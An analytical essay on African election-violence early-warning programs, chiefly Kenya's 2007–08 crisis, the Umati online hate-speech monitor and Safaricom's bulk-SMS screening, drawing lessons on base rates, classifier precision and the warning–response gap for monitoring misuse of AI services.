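# What African election-violence early-warning programs teach about monitoring AI misuse

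## What early warning is and why rare events are hard to detect

In the study of conflict, early warning means collecting and assessing signs of coming violence so that someone can act before it happens. Elections suit early warning because their dates are public, the rivalries are usually old, and votes have set off killing before in several African countries. Election programs monitor online posts, newspapers and radio, collect text-message reports from the public, or forecast which districts are most at risk.

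AI companies and governments have recently begun a related task called misuse monitoring, which means searching for harmful use of AI systems or for threats in what people write. The African programs are older, and researchers have published a good deal about where they went wrong, much of it starting in Kenya.

### Kenya after the December 2007 vote

Kenyans voted on 27 December 2007 in a close presidential race between the incumbent, Mwai Kibaki, and Raila Odinga. Election day was peaceful. Susan Benesch (2014) describes what followed in *Countering Dangerous Speech to Prevent Mass Violence During Kenya's 2013 Elections*. Two days after the vote, the parliamentary results gave Odinga's party 99 seats and Kibaki's 43. The next day, amid rumours of rigging and with five electoral commissioners publicly alleging fraud, Kibaki abruptly took the oath of office. Television showed the confusion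 until the government ordered stations to stop live broadcasting, and violence broke out in many parts of the country almost at once. It killed more than 1,000 people and drove more than half a million from their homes before it stopped in early 2008.

Kenya's police recorded 616 deaths. The Waki commission, the official inquiry into the violence, also examined hospital and post-mortem records and counted 1,133 deaths, 405 of them from gunshots. Human Rights Watch's *Ballots to Bullets* describes police using excessive force against protesters, as well as ethnic killings and reprisals by supporters of both sides. Four years later, Human Rights Watch found that the government had secured prosecutions for only a handful of the killings.

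Hateful language had been building for months. Benesch lists its sources as political speeches, leaflets, posters, radio presenters and their callers, text messages, emails and web posts. Politicians from the Kalenjin, one of Kenya's larger ethnic groups, spoke of Kikuyu neighbours as "grass" to cut or "roots" to pull out. At the end of January 2008, David Kobia shut down Mashada, the popular web forum he ran, because he could not control what people posted even with newly hired moderators.

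Witnesses before the Waki commission blamed vernacular radio most of all, and named the Kalenjin station KASS FM in particular. Vernacular stations broadcast in a local language such as Kalenjin, Luo or Kikuyu. The evidence linking speech to the killing in Kenya is mostly testimony and timing, and it is weaker than the stations' reputation suggests. The Nairobi technology centre iHub, in *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015), gave as its main example a KASS FM presenter who supposedly used code to tell listeners where and when to attack. The commission never obtained a recording of the station from before, during or just after the election, and the International Criminal Court ended its case against the presenter in 2016 without convicting him. iHub also conceded that there were few documented cases of hate speech leading to violence in that period.

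It was enough to change Kenya's policy. A 2008 law made stirring up ethnic hatred an offence, and a new National Cohesion and Integration Commission began to monitor and prosecute it. *Elections and Violent Conflict in Kenya* (Elder, Stigant and Claes, 2014) describes large investments, many of them foreign-funded, in early-warning systems, technology and local peace committees ahead of the 2013 election. Private groups also took part, including Umati, the first project to apply Benesch's test for dangerous speech at scale. The Waki commissioners wanted prompt investigation of broadcasts that incited violence, but advised against unrestricted media monitoring, which they feared would return Kenya to state control.

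### From a sign to an action

Any early-warning program, whatever its technology, has five steps. It collects raw signs, detects the few that matter, verifies them and passes them to someone with the power to act, who must then respond. The guide *Conflict early warning and early response* describes a similar process of data collection, risk analysis and recommendations to chosen recipients. Kenya had plenty of warnings in 2007 but still failed at every step.

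Collection failed first, partly because of language. A program can only assess information that someone on its staff can understand. The district commissioner for Koibatek, in the Rift Valley, told the inquiry that the local stations had done the country no service, then admitted that he had not monitored them, because he did not understand Kalenjin.

Detection means picking out the messages, places or people that matter from everything collected. Kenyan incitement was hard to detect because so much of it was in code. According to the commission's findings on the northern Rift Valley, which Kenya's Nation newspaper printed as *Scale of violence was unexpected*, speakers routinely referred to Kikuyu people as *madoadoa* (spots), *maharagwe* (beans) or *sangara* (wild grass). A search for explicit threats would miss these words, and a search for "beans" would mostly return messages about food.

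Verification means finding out whether a sign is true. In the days around the vote, a crowd of politicians and reporters stormed a police headquarters in Eldoret to inspect a minibus that had supposedly brought in ballot boxes for rigging, but the rumour was false. Other rumours deserved much more attention than they got. The town's police commander told the inquiry that he did not look into talk of incitement because "you only investigate what has been reported", and nobody had made a formal report. That rule saves the police much wasted effort, but it also leaves them unaware of threats wherever witnesses are afraid to complain, as they were in the Rift Valley.

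The commission was most puzzled by the next link, passing the warning on. Nation's *Use of spy agency reports could have averted chaos* recounts that Kenya's spy agency, the National Security Intelligence Service, had warned since September 2007 of violence in named areas. The agency had set out what was likely to happen if either man won, and had urged other agencies to draw up contingency plans and act against people who were inciting or paying gangs. Uasin Gishu, the district around Eldoret, went on to record 230 deaths, more than any other district. Its district commissioner and police commander both testified that they never received the agency's scenarios. But on 29 December the agency's coordinator there had written a brief naming the divisions where Kikuyu residents were at risk, and it went to a committee that the district commissioner chaired. So some of the warning arrived, and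 he still said he had not expected violence after the vote.

Even after a warning, the response can fail. In Molo, a district with a history of clashes, the local security committee had recommended five new police posts in November, but the inquiry found no record that anyone followed this up. In Uasin Gishu, the 600 police officers had no reinforcements and no plan. On 31 December, the committee there heard that Kalenjin youths meant to attack a farm at Kiambaa. The police commander sent officers immediately, but rocks and old tractors blocked the road. By the time the officers got through, attackers had burned down the church with people inside.

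Scholars of conflict prevention use the term "warning–response gap" for the failure to act on a warning that was received. The CIA's 2025 review of the book *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* similarly separates failures to detect or communicate a threat from failures by policymakers to act once they have the warning, and recalls Henry Kissinger's reported remark, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." The distinction affects where money should go as well as who is to blame, because better detection doesn't help if the police won't act. The Waki commissioners could not tell whether officials in Uasin Gishu lacked the means to act or were afraid of offending powerful politicians. A harder problem is that some of the people who would have received the warnings were themselves a danger. Witnesses described police officers who stood by, joined in the attacks or fired into a hospital.

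In his defence, the national police commissioner told the inquiry that nobody could have foreseen violence on that scale. The district commissioner in Uasin Gishu said that people had gone back to their daily business after earlier elections, and a tense referendum in 2005 had passed without incident. The inquiry was unimpressed, understandably given what the spy agency had written. Still, an agency that issues lists of flashpoints for months will include some places that stay quiet, and an officer reading the lists on a given morning cannot know which places those will be.

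### Hate speech and dangerous speech

Programs that monitor language need to define what they are looking for. Hate speech is speech that attacks people for belonging to a group, and its legal definition varies by country. Section 13 of Kenya's 2008 Act covers "threatening, abusive or insulting" words or behaviour where the speaker means to stir up ethnic hatred or is likely to. It leaves out hatred based on religion or gender, while Norway's penal code includes religion and homosexuality. The Dangerous Speech Project, the research group that Benesch founded, argues that such vague laws invite abuse, and points to governments that have used them against journalists, dissenters and minorities in countries including Hungary, India and Rwanda.

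Benesch proposed a narrower target, dangerous speech, which she defines as speech with a reasonable chance of helping to catalyse violence by one group against another. The test is the likely effect on listeners, not the speaker's feelings. Much hate speech fails it because it wounds the people it describes without moving anyone to attack them. Some dangerous speech contains no hatred, such as "They are coming for us tonight", which expresses only fear but can persuade decent people that striking first is self-defence. The project calls this pattern "accusation in a mirror".

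To judge how dangerous a message is, Benesch looks at five factors:

- The speaker: a politician, elder or preacher with influence over the listeners is more dangerous than a stranger, though anonymity sometimes adds to a message's force.
- The audience: people who are already afraid, or who carry an old trauma or grievance, are easier to move.
- The content: the message may compare people to vermin, claim that they threaten the group's survival or purity, or call for violence outright.
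- The context: earlier rounds of killing, and quarrels over land or other resources, give words a meaning they would lack elsewhere.
- The medium: a station that is its listeners' only source of news carries more weight than one voice among many.

Of these, only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience are always necessary. The assessment places speech on a spectrum from harmless to very dangerous. A list of forbidden words can't do this, because the same sentence can be a joke in one town and an order in another. The person judging it has to know the language and the local history. This makes automation difficult, because a classifier, a program that scores or labels a text, account or place as belonging to a category, usually receives little besides the content.

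The inventors of the concept of dangerous speech acknowledge that nobody can normally prove that a given message caused a given attack. The Dangerous Speech Project therefore describes calling speech dangerous as "an educated, systematic guess", and two careful monitors may guess differently. Researchers also disagree about how the category relates to hate speech. iHub treated dangerous speech as a subset of hate speech, while Benesch's group says the two only partly overlap. The distinction affects what monitors find, because a team that collects only hateful messages will miss messages that express fear rather than hatred.

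### The arithmetic of rare events

Even when the definition is clear and a classifier applies it fairly well, most of its alarms can be wrong if the events are rare, because false alarms from the many other cases can outnumber the correct ones.

Four quantities are needed. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases examined that are truly of the kind sought. Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, and it is the figure that matters most to whoever has to act on a flag. The first three determine the fourth:

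precision = recall × base rate ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all messages that are dangerous and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless but flagged. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are dangerous, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which would be respectable for a task like this.

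| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Ninety of the 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%, so reviewers read about eleven harmless messages for each dangerous one they find. Precision is this low even with a decent classifier because harmless messages outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless messages produces many more false flags than correct ones.

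Even perfect recall would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, so reducing false alarms on harmless messages improves precision far more than catching the last few dangerous ones. The base rate, which engineers can't control, matters just as much. If 1% of messages were dangerous, as might happen in a very bad week, the original classifier's precision would be 48%. In a quiet month with ten dangerous messages in 100,000, it would be below 1%. Precision measured during one election is therefore a poor guide to the next election, or to an ordinary year in the same country.

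Accuracy, the share of all cases a system gets right, is misleading here. The classifier in the table is 99.0% accurate, but a program that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate.

The usual adjustment is to move the threshold, the level of evidence at which the system flags a case. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Suppose that raising it cut the false positive rate to 0.1% but also cut recall to 60%. Precision would be 38%, and the system would miss 40 dangerous messages instead of 10. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on what happens after a message is flagged. If a trained person only reads the message, a program can accept a precision of 8%. If the police visit the sender, that precision would mean that more than nine in ten visits went to people who had done nothing.

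This is why verification needs to be a separate step. Suppose human reviewers read all 1,089 flagged messages, recognise 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless ones. They pass on 81 dangerous messages and about 50 harmless ones, which raises precision to 62%. But they also miss nine dangerous messages that the classifier caught, and the reading takes about 36 hours at two minutes a message. The gain is smaller if the reviewers make the same mistakes as the classifier, as they may well do when neither can interpret the dialect.

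Recall is the harder figure to check. The ten missed messages are among 98,911 that nobody has looked at, and a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. A program's staff can therefore know its false alarms well but have almost no idea what it misses. Outbreaks of violence are rarer than dangerous messages, and Kenya holds a general election only about every five years, so there are very few past elections from which to learn the warning signs.

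### What misuse monitoring consists of

AI companies and governments work along the same five links. A company's classifiers score conversations or accounts, and staff review the highest-scoring ones. The company may then refuse requests, close the account or refer the case to the police or another authority. Governments receive these referrals and also search public posts for threats. Some targets are individuals who may be planning violence, and others are organised groups. In its *June 2026 Threat Report*, OpenAI described accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts, automate logins and polish work reports about avoiding detection. Collection is especially weak because a company sees only its own service. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that such activity is seldom confined to one platform and sometimes moves between AI models. In *Disrupting malicious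 uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. These are true flags, and recall can't be calculated without also knowing how many networks went unnoticed.

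## Umati: monitoring online speech before Kenya's 2013 election

Kenyans next chose a president on 4 March 2013, in another close race between Raila Odinga, who believed that Kibaki had stolen the 2007 election from him, and Uhuru Kenyatta. In September 2012, iHub's research team and Ushahidi, a non-profit that had mapped reports of violence during the 2008 crisis, began reading what Kenyans wrote online. They named the project Umati, Swahili for "crowd", took on Benesch as adviser and ran it until May 2013. Many Kenyans believed that text messages and web posts had helped spread the killing five years earlier, but hardly anyone had kept copies. Umati was partly an attempt to keep a record this time.

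### How the monitors worked

Umati relied on people to find and judge the posts. It began with five monitors, each reading for eight hours a day. Four came from the largest ethnic groups and covered Kikuyu, Luhya, Kalenjin and Luo. The fifth covered Kiswahili, the national language, and Sheng, a slang that mixes Kiswahili with English. A sixth, from the Somali community, joined in February 2013, a month before the vote. The monitors also read English. In ITWeb Africa's *Kenya's online hate speech 'spiked' before March elections* (2013), iHub's research manager, Angela Crandall, explained that software might not be able to interpret hate speech in so many vernaculars.

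The monitors went through blogs, forums, online newspapers, Facebook pages and groups, Twitter timelines and the video streams of the big media houses. They recorded a statement only if it attacked people for belonging to a group and contained either a call to violent action or one of three "hallmarks" of dangerous speech. The hallmarks were comparing people to animals or insects, claiming that another group was about to attack, and claiming that outsiders were spoiling the group's purity.

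The monitor then pasted the statement into an online form with 17 questions. Some were clerical, such as the link, the writer's name or handle and the language. Others required the monitor to judge whether the text used a proverb or code, who was likely to act on it, what place and event it mentioned, and how much reaction it had drawn. The monitor ended up with two scores from 1 to 3, one for the speaker's influence over the audience and one for how inflammatory the text was. A call to discriminate scored 1 or 2 for content, and a call to riot or loot scored 2 or 3. Any call to beat, kill or forcibly evict scored 3, as did the hallmarks about threat and purity. iHub thought the two scores captured three of Benesch's five factors: content, context and the speaker's influence.

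The scores determined the category:

| | Little influence | Some influence | A lot of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely inflammatory | Offensive | Offensive | Moderately dangerous |
| Moderately inflammatory | Moderately dangerous | Moderately dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
| Extremely inflammatory | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous |

One comment in the collection demanded that members of an ethnic group leave a region and that their businesses burn to ashes. It qualifies for the form because it targets a group and calls for violence. If an ordinary commenter wrote it and few people reacted, its influence score would be 1. The demand that people leave would raise its content score to 3, which would put the comment in the extremely dangerous category. But iHub's *Umati* (2013), an interim report on the first months, lists this comment among the calls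 to loot. A monitor who ticked only "loot" and scored the content 2 would have put it in the middle category.

It is also uncertain which rule the monitors used to sort comments, and this affects any count of extremely dangerous speech. iHub's 2015 description of the method gives two different versions of the rule. The table above follows the written formula, under which a call to kill is always extremely dangerous. The diagrams swap the two scores, so a call to kill by someone with little influence is only moderately dangerous, while any hateful comment by a very influential speaker is extremely dangerous. The interim report fits the diagrams better, since it mentions very inflammatory comments that monitors put in the middle category because the writer had limited influence.

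### What they collected

Accounts differ on how many statements Umati collected. Benesch gives 5,683 over eight months, and the journalist Judie Kaberia's *Too Little Action on Hate Speech* (2013) gives the same number for October 2012 to May 2013. *Umati*, a retrospective by members of the team (Okune, Mak'Anyengo and colleagues, 2018), puts the first phase at more than 6,600 incidents, and iHub's 2015 account gives more than 7,000 statements. None of these accounts explains the difference. The larger totals may include statements that the team later dropped, since iHub went back through the collection to correct mistakes. Benesch puts Facebook's share at over 83% and Twitter's at under 5%, while iHub gives 90% and 3%, which also suggests that they counted different sets of statements. The lower total is preferable because Benesch was citing the project's final report.

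The accounts agree that about a quarter of the statements were calls to kill, beat or forcibly evict people because of the group they belonged to. By Benesch's total, that is roughly 1,400 statements, far more than the team had expected. She adds that 94% of the people who posted hateful or dangerous speech did so under a name. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting's *Kenyan Authorities in the Dock Over Hate Speech* took a similar figure to mean that writers did not hide their real identities, but Umati counted pseudonyms as names. The 94% figure is therefore poor evidence for iHub's conclusion that the writers were not worried about being associated with what they wrote.

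The numbers rose steeply around the vote. ITWeb Africa reported 122 offensive statements in February and 405 in March. Extremely dangerous statements rose from 197 to 321, an increase of 63%. IWPR quoted the project's finding that calls to kill increased sharply in March, after months in which calls to discriminate had been the most common.

Kenyans voted on 4 March, so nearly all of the March total could have come from the vote count and the court case that followed, which limits its value as early warning. Before the vote the signs were mixed. iHub saw extremely dangerous statements decline between November and January, and guessed that the Christmas holiday explained the dip in December. Benesch recalls that in January the monitors found inflammatory speech growing in both volume and virulence, which worried the team enough to start a campaign against false rumours, Nipe Ukweli ("Give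 me truth"). Both accounts can be true, since the decline concerned only the worst category, but an official in late January would have had conflicting evidence about whether the danger was rising.

The monthly figures are also counts, and the base rate is unknown because the monitors did not record how many harmless posts they read. A higher count could reflect more hatred, more Kenyans posting about politics or more hours of monitoring. The project added its Somali monitor in February and, at some point, a weekend team.

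iHub noticed, too, that most dangerous speech came in response to events. Its list of triggers includes grenade attacks, a minibus strike, opinion polls, party nominations and a defeat for the football club Gor Mahia. Speech that follows an attack can't warn anyone of that attack. At best it can warn of reprisals.

### The violence that did not come

Voting was calm, and Kenyans waited five tense days for a result. Odinga lost, alleged rigging and took his case to the Supreme Court, which ruled against him, and the peace held. Communal violence had killed more than 477 people during 2012 and early 2013, according to a Human Rights Watch count that Benesch cites, and on the night before the vote attackers killed at least 13 people in Mombasa and Kilifi, on the coast. But nothing resembled the violence of 2008, and Kaberia found no reported violence known to have started on social media.

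iHub drew a modest conclusion from this. Online hate speech cannot be relied on alone as a precursor to violence, it wrote, and is more useful as a glimpse of the conversations that Kenyans have offline and the tensions behind them.

That leaves open why the threats came to nothing. Perhaps people who write such threats on Facebook seldom mean to carry them out. Facebook users were also a poor sample of the country. By Benesch's figures, just over 35% of Kenyans were online in early 2013 and about half of those used Facebook, so the monitors were mostly reading posts from about a sixth of the population, which was disproportionately urban, educated and wealthy. In *The Ethnic Hate Speech Was Networked* (2013), Jacinta Maweu of the University of Nairobi argues that Kenyans fought their ethnic war online this time instead of in the streets, and that social media worked as an opium that kept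 the country quiet. If she is right, a rise in online hatred could even be reassuring. Her evidence is 30 messages that she chose for being offensive or inciting. They show that the anger existed, but not that the people who wrote them would otherwise have taken to the streets.

The other possibility is that the danger was real and Kenyans averted it. Foreign governments and Kenyan organisations spent millions of dollars on peace programs, footballers and soldiers appealed for calm, and the big media companies held back news of the coast attacks until voting had been under way for hours. The International Criminal Court was prosecuting Kenyatta and his running mate, William Ruto, over the earlier violence, and Benesch thinks this probably deterred others from incitement. Odinga could appeal to a reformed judiciary. Kenyatta is Kikuyu and Ruto is Kalenjin. The two groups had been on opposite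 sides of the worst violence in the Rift Valley, but voters from both overwhelmingly backed the joint ticket. This alliance, which had nothing to do with monitoring, may have mattered more than any peace campaign.

Benesch accepts that nobody can measure what each effort contributed, but calls it undeniable that the peace messages as a whole played a significant role. She helped run some of those efforts, and "undeniable" is too strong for one election with nothing to compare it to. Some of Odinga's supporters thought the peace campaign had suppressed legitimate dissent.

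Umati's data can't show whether the threats were false signals or prevention succeeded, because either would leave a record of many threats and few attacks. Telling them apart would require comparing similar places with and without prevention, or following up individual threats. The form had fields for the place and event that a statement mentioned, so the team could in principle have checked whether violence followed there. But it would also have needed to know whether anyone had intervened, and it didn't get that information. Umati forwarded its worst cases to Uchaguzi, a platform on which citizens reported election problems by text message and online. Lucas (2014), in *Methods for monitoring and mapping online hate speech*, notes that Uchaguzi passed threats on to the appropriate agencies but had no feedback loop to confirm what they did. Neither of iHub's reports gives an example of a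 flagged post that led someone to stop an attack. There may have been one, but without a documented case it is hard to credit the monitoring itself with any of the calm.

### Why so little came from Twitter

The gap between Facebook and Twitter was so wide that the team looked for a cause. Benesch points out that some difference was to be expected, because Twitter users know that strangers will read their posts, while Facebook users often assume, sometimes wrongly, that they are among like-minded friends. The two sites probably also had different users. She thought the gap was too large for these factors alone to explain, and the team noticed something else, which it named "KOT cuffing" after the hashtag for Kenyans on Twitter. Twitter users openly shunned tweets they found unacceptable and ridiculed whoever had posted them until that person retracted the tweet or even closed the account.

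This is counterspeech, meaning speech intended to reduce hatred or violence. iHub gives another example from Mombasa, where riots followed the death of the Muslim cleric Aboud Rogo. When tweets claimed that a church was burning, a user went there and posted a photograph of the church, intact, with the words "Stop the lies!" Nanjira Sambuli, who later led Umati, lists other tactics the team observed, such as flooding a discussion with positive messages or hijacking an inflammatory story with satire.

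Whether cuffing reduced hatred on Twitter is untested, though Benesch said she hoped to investigate it. The figures would look much the same if cuffing only removed tweets before the monitors found them. They are also shares of what six people collected, so they depend on where those people spent their time and how well their search tools worked on each site. Still, the observation about cuffing was one of Umati's more useful ones, because the monitors watched how people responded to hateful speech as well as counting it.

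### The language of the posts

Umati recruited monitors by mother tongue, a reasonable choice after the failures of 2007, but they found very few statements purely in ethnic languages. Kenyans online mostly wrote in English, Kiswahili, Sheng or Kenyan English slang.

The vernacular monitors were still necessary. Many of the examples in the interim report switch between English and Kiswahili within a sentence (code-mixing), and the worst word is often the one that an English reader would have to look up. The report lists more than two dozen animal names and other insults the monitors had found, including *madoadoa*, the "spots" of 2007. The finding also covers only what the monitors could see. They looked at some private Facebook groups, but the form had no box for WhatsApp, and iHub warned that dangerous speech might move from monitored media to WhatsApp groups, private pages and face-to-face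 meetings.

Some Kenyans thought that hate speech had already moved once. Stanley Cheruiyot, an assistant police commissioner, told IWPR that his force had given officers recorders to monitor political rallies, only for the offence to be "displaced to social media". Umati's report for March made a similar claim. Displacement, in which watched behaviour moves to an unwatched place or channel, is plausible here because broadcasters had become much more careful. But internet use was growing fast, and Crandall told IWPR that the number of Kenyans with mobile phones had risen from eight million in 2008 to over 30 million. Online hatred would probably have increased even if radio had not changed.

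### Whose definition, and who gets the names

In May 2013 an exploratory iHub survey found that the public defined hate speech much more broadly than Umati did. Respondents counted personal insults, propaganda and negative comments about politicians as hate speech. Umati counted abuse of a politician only if it attacked the person as a member of a group. Kenyan law covered only ethnic hatred, while Umati also recorded attacks on women, gay people and religious groups. Milly Lwanga, deputy chair of the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, told IWPR that many of the conversations causing alarm were not really hate speech under the law.

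A program that relies on public reports would therefore receive many complaints about rudeness to candidates, and if a program referred its own findings to prosecutors, the prosecutors would reject many of them.

Umati tried to keep its distance from prosecution, but it also referred speech to the authorities. It described itself as "a civil society project, not a legal or policing body", and it left the speaker's intent out of its test because intent matters for proving a crime and Umati was trying to prevent violence. The same interim report invited citizens to send in examples so that the team could inform "the relevant authorities", and Crandall told ITWeb Africa that Umati reported potentially harmful speech to the police or the commission. Umati's database recorded the name or handle of every writer alongside the words, so anyone whose comment was in it had to rely on the team's discretion.

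Few people faced consequences. By July 2013 the commission had opened six investigations into online hate speech, and only one of the suspects, the blogger Robert Alai, had been charged. Two of the six were well-known bloggers, and staff at the media organisation Internews complained to Kaberia that the commission was pursuing well-known people when most dangerous speech came from ordinary citizens. Facebook refused the commission's request to take down a page that rejected any further president from one ethnic group. Kyalo Mwendi, who handled the commission's legal matters, said that it could investigate only after a complaint, much as the Eldoret police commander had said about 2007. Kenyan lawyers pointed out that the commission's Act let it investigate without one.

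### Tired monitors and the attempt to automate

The work was dull and unpleasant. If the monitors worked only on weekdays, the 5,683 statements they recorded in eight months come to about six per person per day, so each monitor read for more than an hour to find one. The statements ranged from insults and stereotypes to calls to kill. Monitors had to switch between four or five computer programs to search for a statement and record it. iHub offered free counselling, better pay, lunches and up to three days' leave every three months, but productivity still dropped, and monitors kept raising false alarms and missing posts. The project had to replace or retrain them after three to five months.

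iHub published no rate for either kind of error, so Umati's precision and recall are unknown. The errors it did describe were serious. Checking the collection, the team found several calls for forced eviction filed as merely offensive, and had to comb through the data again at considerable cost. It concluded that there was a large margin of error in applying the method, and that the work was "more an art than an exact science". Expansion was expensive too, because every new monitor needed training, a desk and an iMac.

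From July 2013 the team tried to build software that could take over part of the work, with funding from the MacArthur Foundation. Two years later the parts had reached very different stages:

| Tool | Job | State in July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Trawler | Collect posts from Facebook, Twitter and the comment service Disqus | In use |
| Sieve | Discard harmless posts by searching for discriminatory words | Incomplete |
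| Tagger | Fill in the form | Could only mark tweets true or false |
| Bucket | Sort statements into the three categories | Incomplete |
| Report Generator | Track the general mood on Twitter after events | In use |

Gathering posts was easier than judging what they meant, and the tools for judging were unfinished. A word search can find the name of an ethnic group next to a verb such as "kill", but iHub did not expect its software to recognise the hallmarks of dangerous speech, and doubted that it could spot discrimination expressed without harsh words. The plan became to have software collect posts and record the plain facts about them, and to have people who knew the country classify them.

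iHub had hoped to finish the tool by the end of 2015. Sambuli's later description is of tools that partly automated the collection of hate speech, and the team released their code for anyone to use. The manual method travelled further: iHub supported similar projects in Nigeria, Myanmar and South Sudan, and monitors in Ethiopia adopted the method for the 2015 elections there. The research group itself, by Okune and colleagues' dates, lasted until 2017.

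## Safaricom: a phone company screens political text messages

Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, could stop a message before anyone received it, whereas Umati's monitors could only read what Kenyans had already posted. Safaricom's position is the closest of the African programs to an AI company's, because both are private businesses that handle other people's words and have to decide which ones to refuse.

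Text messages had a bad reputation in Kenya after the 2007 election. Purdon, Tripathi and Wachenfeld's *Corporate Responses to Hate Speech in the 2013 Kenya Presidential Elections* (2014) reproduces one that asked readers to list the Luos they knew at work or on their estates and say how those people's children got to school. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Killer SMS* (2013), a big phone company sent a text urging peace during the post-election crisis, but "an avalanche of murderous messages" overwhelmed it. By 2013 Safaricom had about 65% of Kenya's mobile market, and the Kenyan state owned 35% of the company.

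### The rules for bulk messages

Safaricom screened only political bulk messages, which are single texts sent to thousands of subscribers at once. A party or candidate pays a content service provider, a firm that handles such mailings, and the provider pays the operator to deliver the text. Safaricom did not monitor texts between individuals because it believed that doing so would violate privacy.

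Bob Collymore, the chief executive, and his senior policy staff wrote the rules and issued them in June 2012, nine months before the vote. They consulted the National Cohesion and Integration Commission, the telecoms regulator, the electoral commission and the registrar of political parties, and they studied earlier hate-speech prosecutions. The company was open about wanting to avoid liability as well as violence. Civil-society groups complained that it had drafted the rules without enough transparency. The regulator's own version, the Communications Commission of Kenya's *Guidelines for Prevention of Transmission of Undesirable Bulk Political Messages Content* (2012), has an August date, though Pambazuka News (2012) was still reporting the measures in late October. The two sets of rules are much alike:

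| | Safaricom, June 2012 | Regulator, August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 48 hours, and no requests in the last two days before the vote | 48 hours, with delivery only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. |
| What the sender submits | Exact text, signed authorisation, party registration papers or ID | The same, plus the intended time of sending |
| Language | English or Kiswahili | English or Kiswahili |
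| Who judges the text | Senior managers from two departments | The operator, within 18 hours |
| Doubtful texts | Go to the cohesion commission | Go to the cohesion commission, which has 24 hours to reply |
| Criticism of individuals | No "unnecessary attacks" | No attacks |

Both versions also banned abusive language and anything that might expose a group to hatred. Safaricom refused bulk texts from providers abroad because their sender codes could hide who was behind a message. The regulator's rules made the provider legally responsible for the content. If a text caused an unforeseen uproar, the operator could stop further sending and the party had to apologise to every recipient.

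Accounts differ on who vetted the messages. Nation's *CCK issues new rules to curb hate speech in campaigns* reported that politicians had to submit their texts to the state regulator, while The Commonwealth says the operators and the regulator vetted them together. The guidelines assigned the vetting to the operator. So in practice the state set the standard, a company applied it, and a state commission decided the hard cases.

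In 2007, officials did not monitor Kalenjin radio because they could not understand it. Safaricom's managers avoided this problem because the language rule barred texts in Kalenjin. The rule took little effort to apply, but it shut out candidates whose voters read neither permitted language. It also did not keep out coded terms such as *madoadoa*, the "spots" of 2007, which is a Kiswahili word.

### What the screening caught

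The best figures come from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), whose researcher Lucy Purdon spent election week at Safaricom's headquarters. Between 1 June 2012 and 2 March 2013, Safaricom received 68 requests from 27 clients, covering 963,762 texts, and vetted 62 of the requests within 48 hours.

Accounts differ on how many requests Safaricom refused. Purdon and colleagues list three that it blocked or referred. One came from someone falsely claiming to be a member of parliament, and another had a signature that did not match the ID. The third concerned land rights, an explosive subject in Kenya, and the cohesion commission eventually approved it. But *Safaricom's bulk SMS filter on hate speech now a global case study* (Gathura, 2013) quotes Purdon as saying the company rejected at least 18, for faults such as a missing copy of an ID. The higher figure may include requests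 that clients corrected and resubmitted.

On either count, there is no documented case of the screening catching a hateful text. The known refusals were about paperwork and identity, and the one text held up for its content turned out to be acceptable. The rules may still have deterred incitement, since a party that has to hand over its exact words with a signature is unlikely to submit it, but there is no way to count the texts that were never submitted. At least one bad message got through when hackers broke into a provider's system and sent a text attacking an individual. Gathura, apparently describing the same incident, says the text called a candidate an alcoholic.

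Critics accused Safaricom of picking "low-hanging fruit", and text volumes support the criticism. Gathura reports the regulator's estimate that Kenyans sent four billion texts between January and March 2013, 94% of them on Safaricom's network. The total number of political texts Safaricom vetted in nine months was about 1/3,900 of the number of texts it carried in those three months.

### A claim of 300,000 blocked texts a day

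The government made far bigger claims. HumanIPO's *300,000 hate speech SMSs blocked every day* quotes Bitange Ndemo, the top civil servant in the information ministry, as saying that operators blocked that many hate texts daily. Mary Ombara, the government's director of public communications, said that software searched for words such as "kill" and that the context was then examined.

Nobody outside the operators can check this claim, and it fits badly with the other figures. Four billion texts in three months is about 44 million a day, so the operators would have been blocking about one text in 150. If people did the second check and spent ten seconds on each text, checking just the 300,000 blocked each day would have taken more than 100 staff working eight hours each. Safaricom also said it did not block private texts on any criteria. If that is true, the other networks would have had to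 block about one in nine of the texts they carried.

Warigia Bowman, a public policy scholar at the University of Arkansas, and the physicist J. David Bowman also think the figure is unlikely, because it would have strained the operators' capacity. They suggest that Ndemo may have wanted to remind Kenyans of the state's power to punish. A false claim could still have made people more careful about what they sent.

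### State control and self-restraint

In *Censorship or self-control?*, Bowman and Bowman (2016) examine what Kenyans actually texted each other. They argue that the state relied on regulation, a heavy security presence and citizens' willingness to censor themselves. SIM card buyers had to register with an ID, and operators had to give the regulator those records on request. In February 2013 the cohesion commission flagged insults in Kikuyu, Luo and Kalenjin, including words for animals. Anyone who spread hatred by text risked a fine or three years in prison.

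The study had two parts. In election week, researchers interviewed 101 people in ten counties as they left the polls and copied down the texts those people had received, word for word where possible. About a year later, the polling firm Ipsos Synovate asked a representative sample of at least 2,000 Kenyans whether they remembered getting a text about politics on election day, and what it was about.

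About half of the voters interviewed and a fifth of those polled had received a political text. Two-thirds of the poll recipients remembered one urging them to vote or asking whether they had. So few remembered a hateful text about an ethnic group that the researchers found the answers hard to analyse. All of them lived in rural parts of three of the eight former provinces. Nobody interviewed reported a text that called for an attack on an ethnic group or used any of the flagged words, though twelve people had received something they found threatening. One text read, "You should not vote, you daughter of Osama bin Laden."

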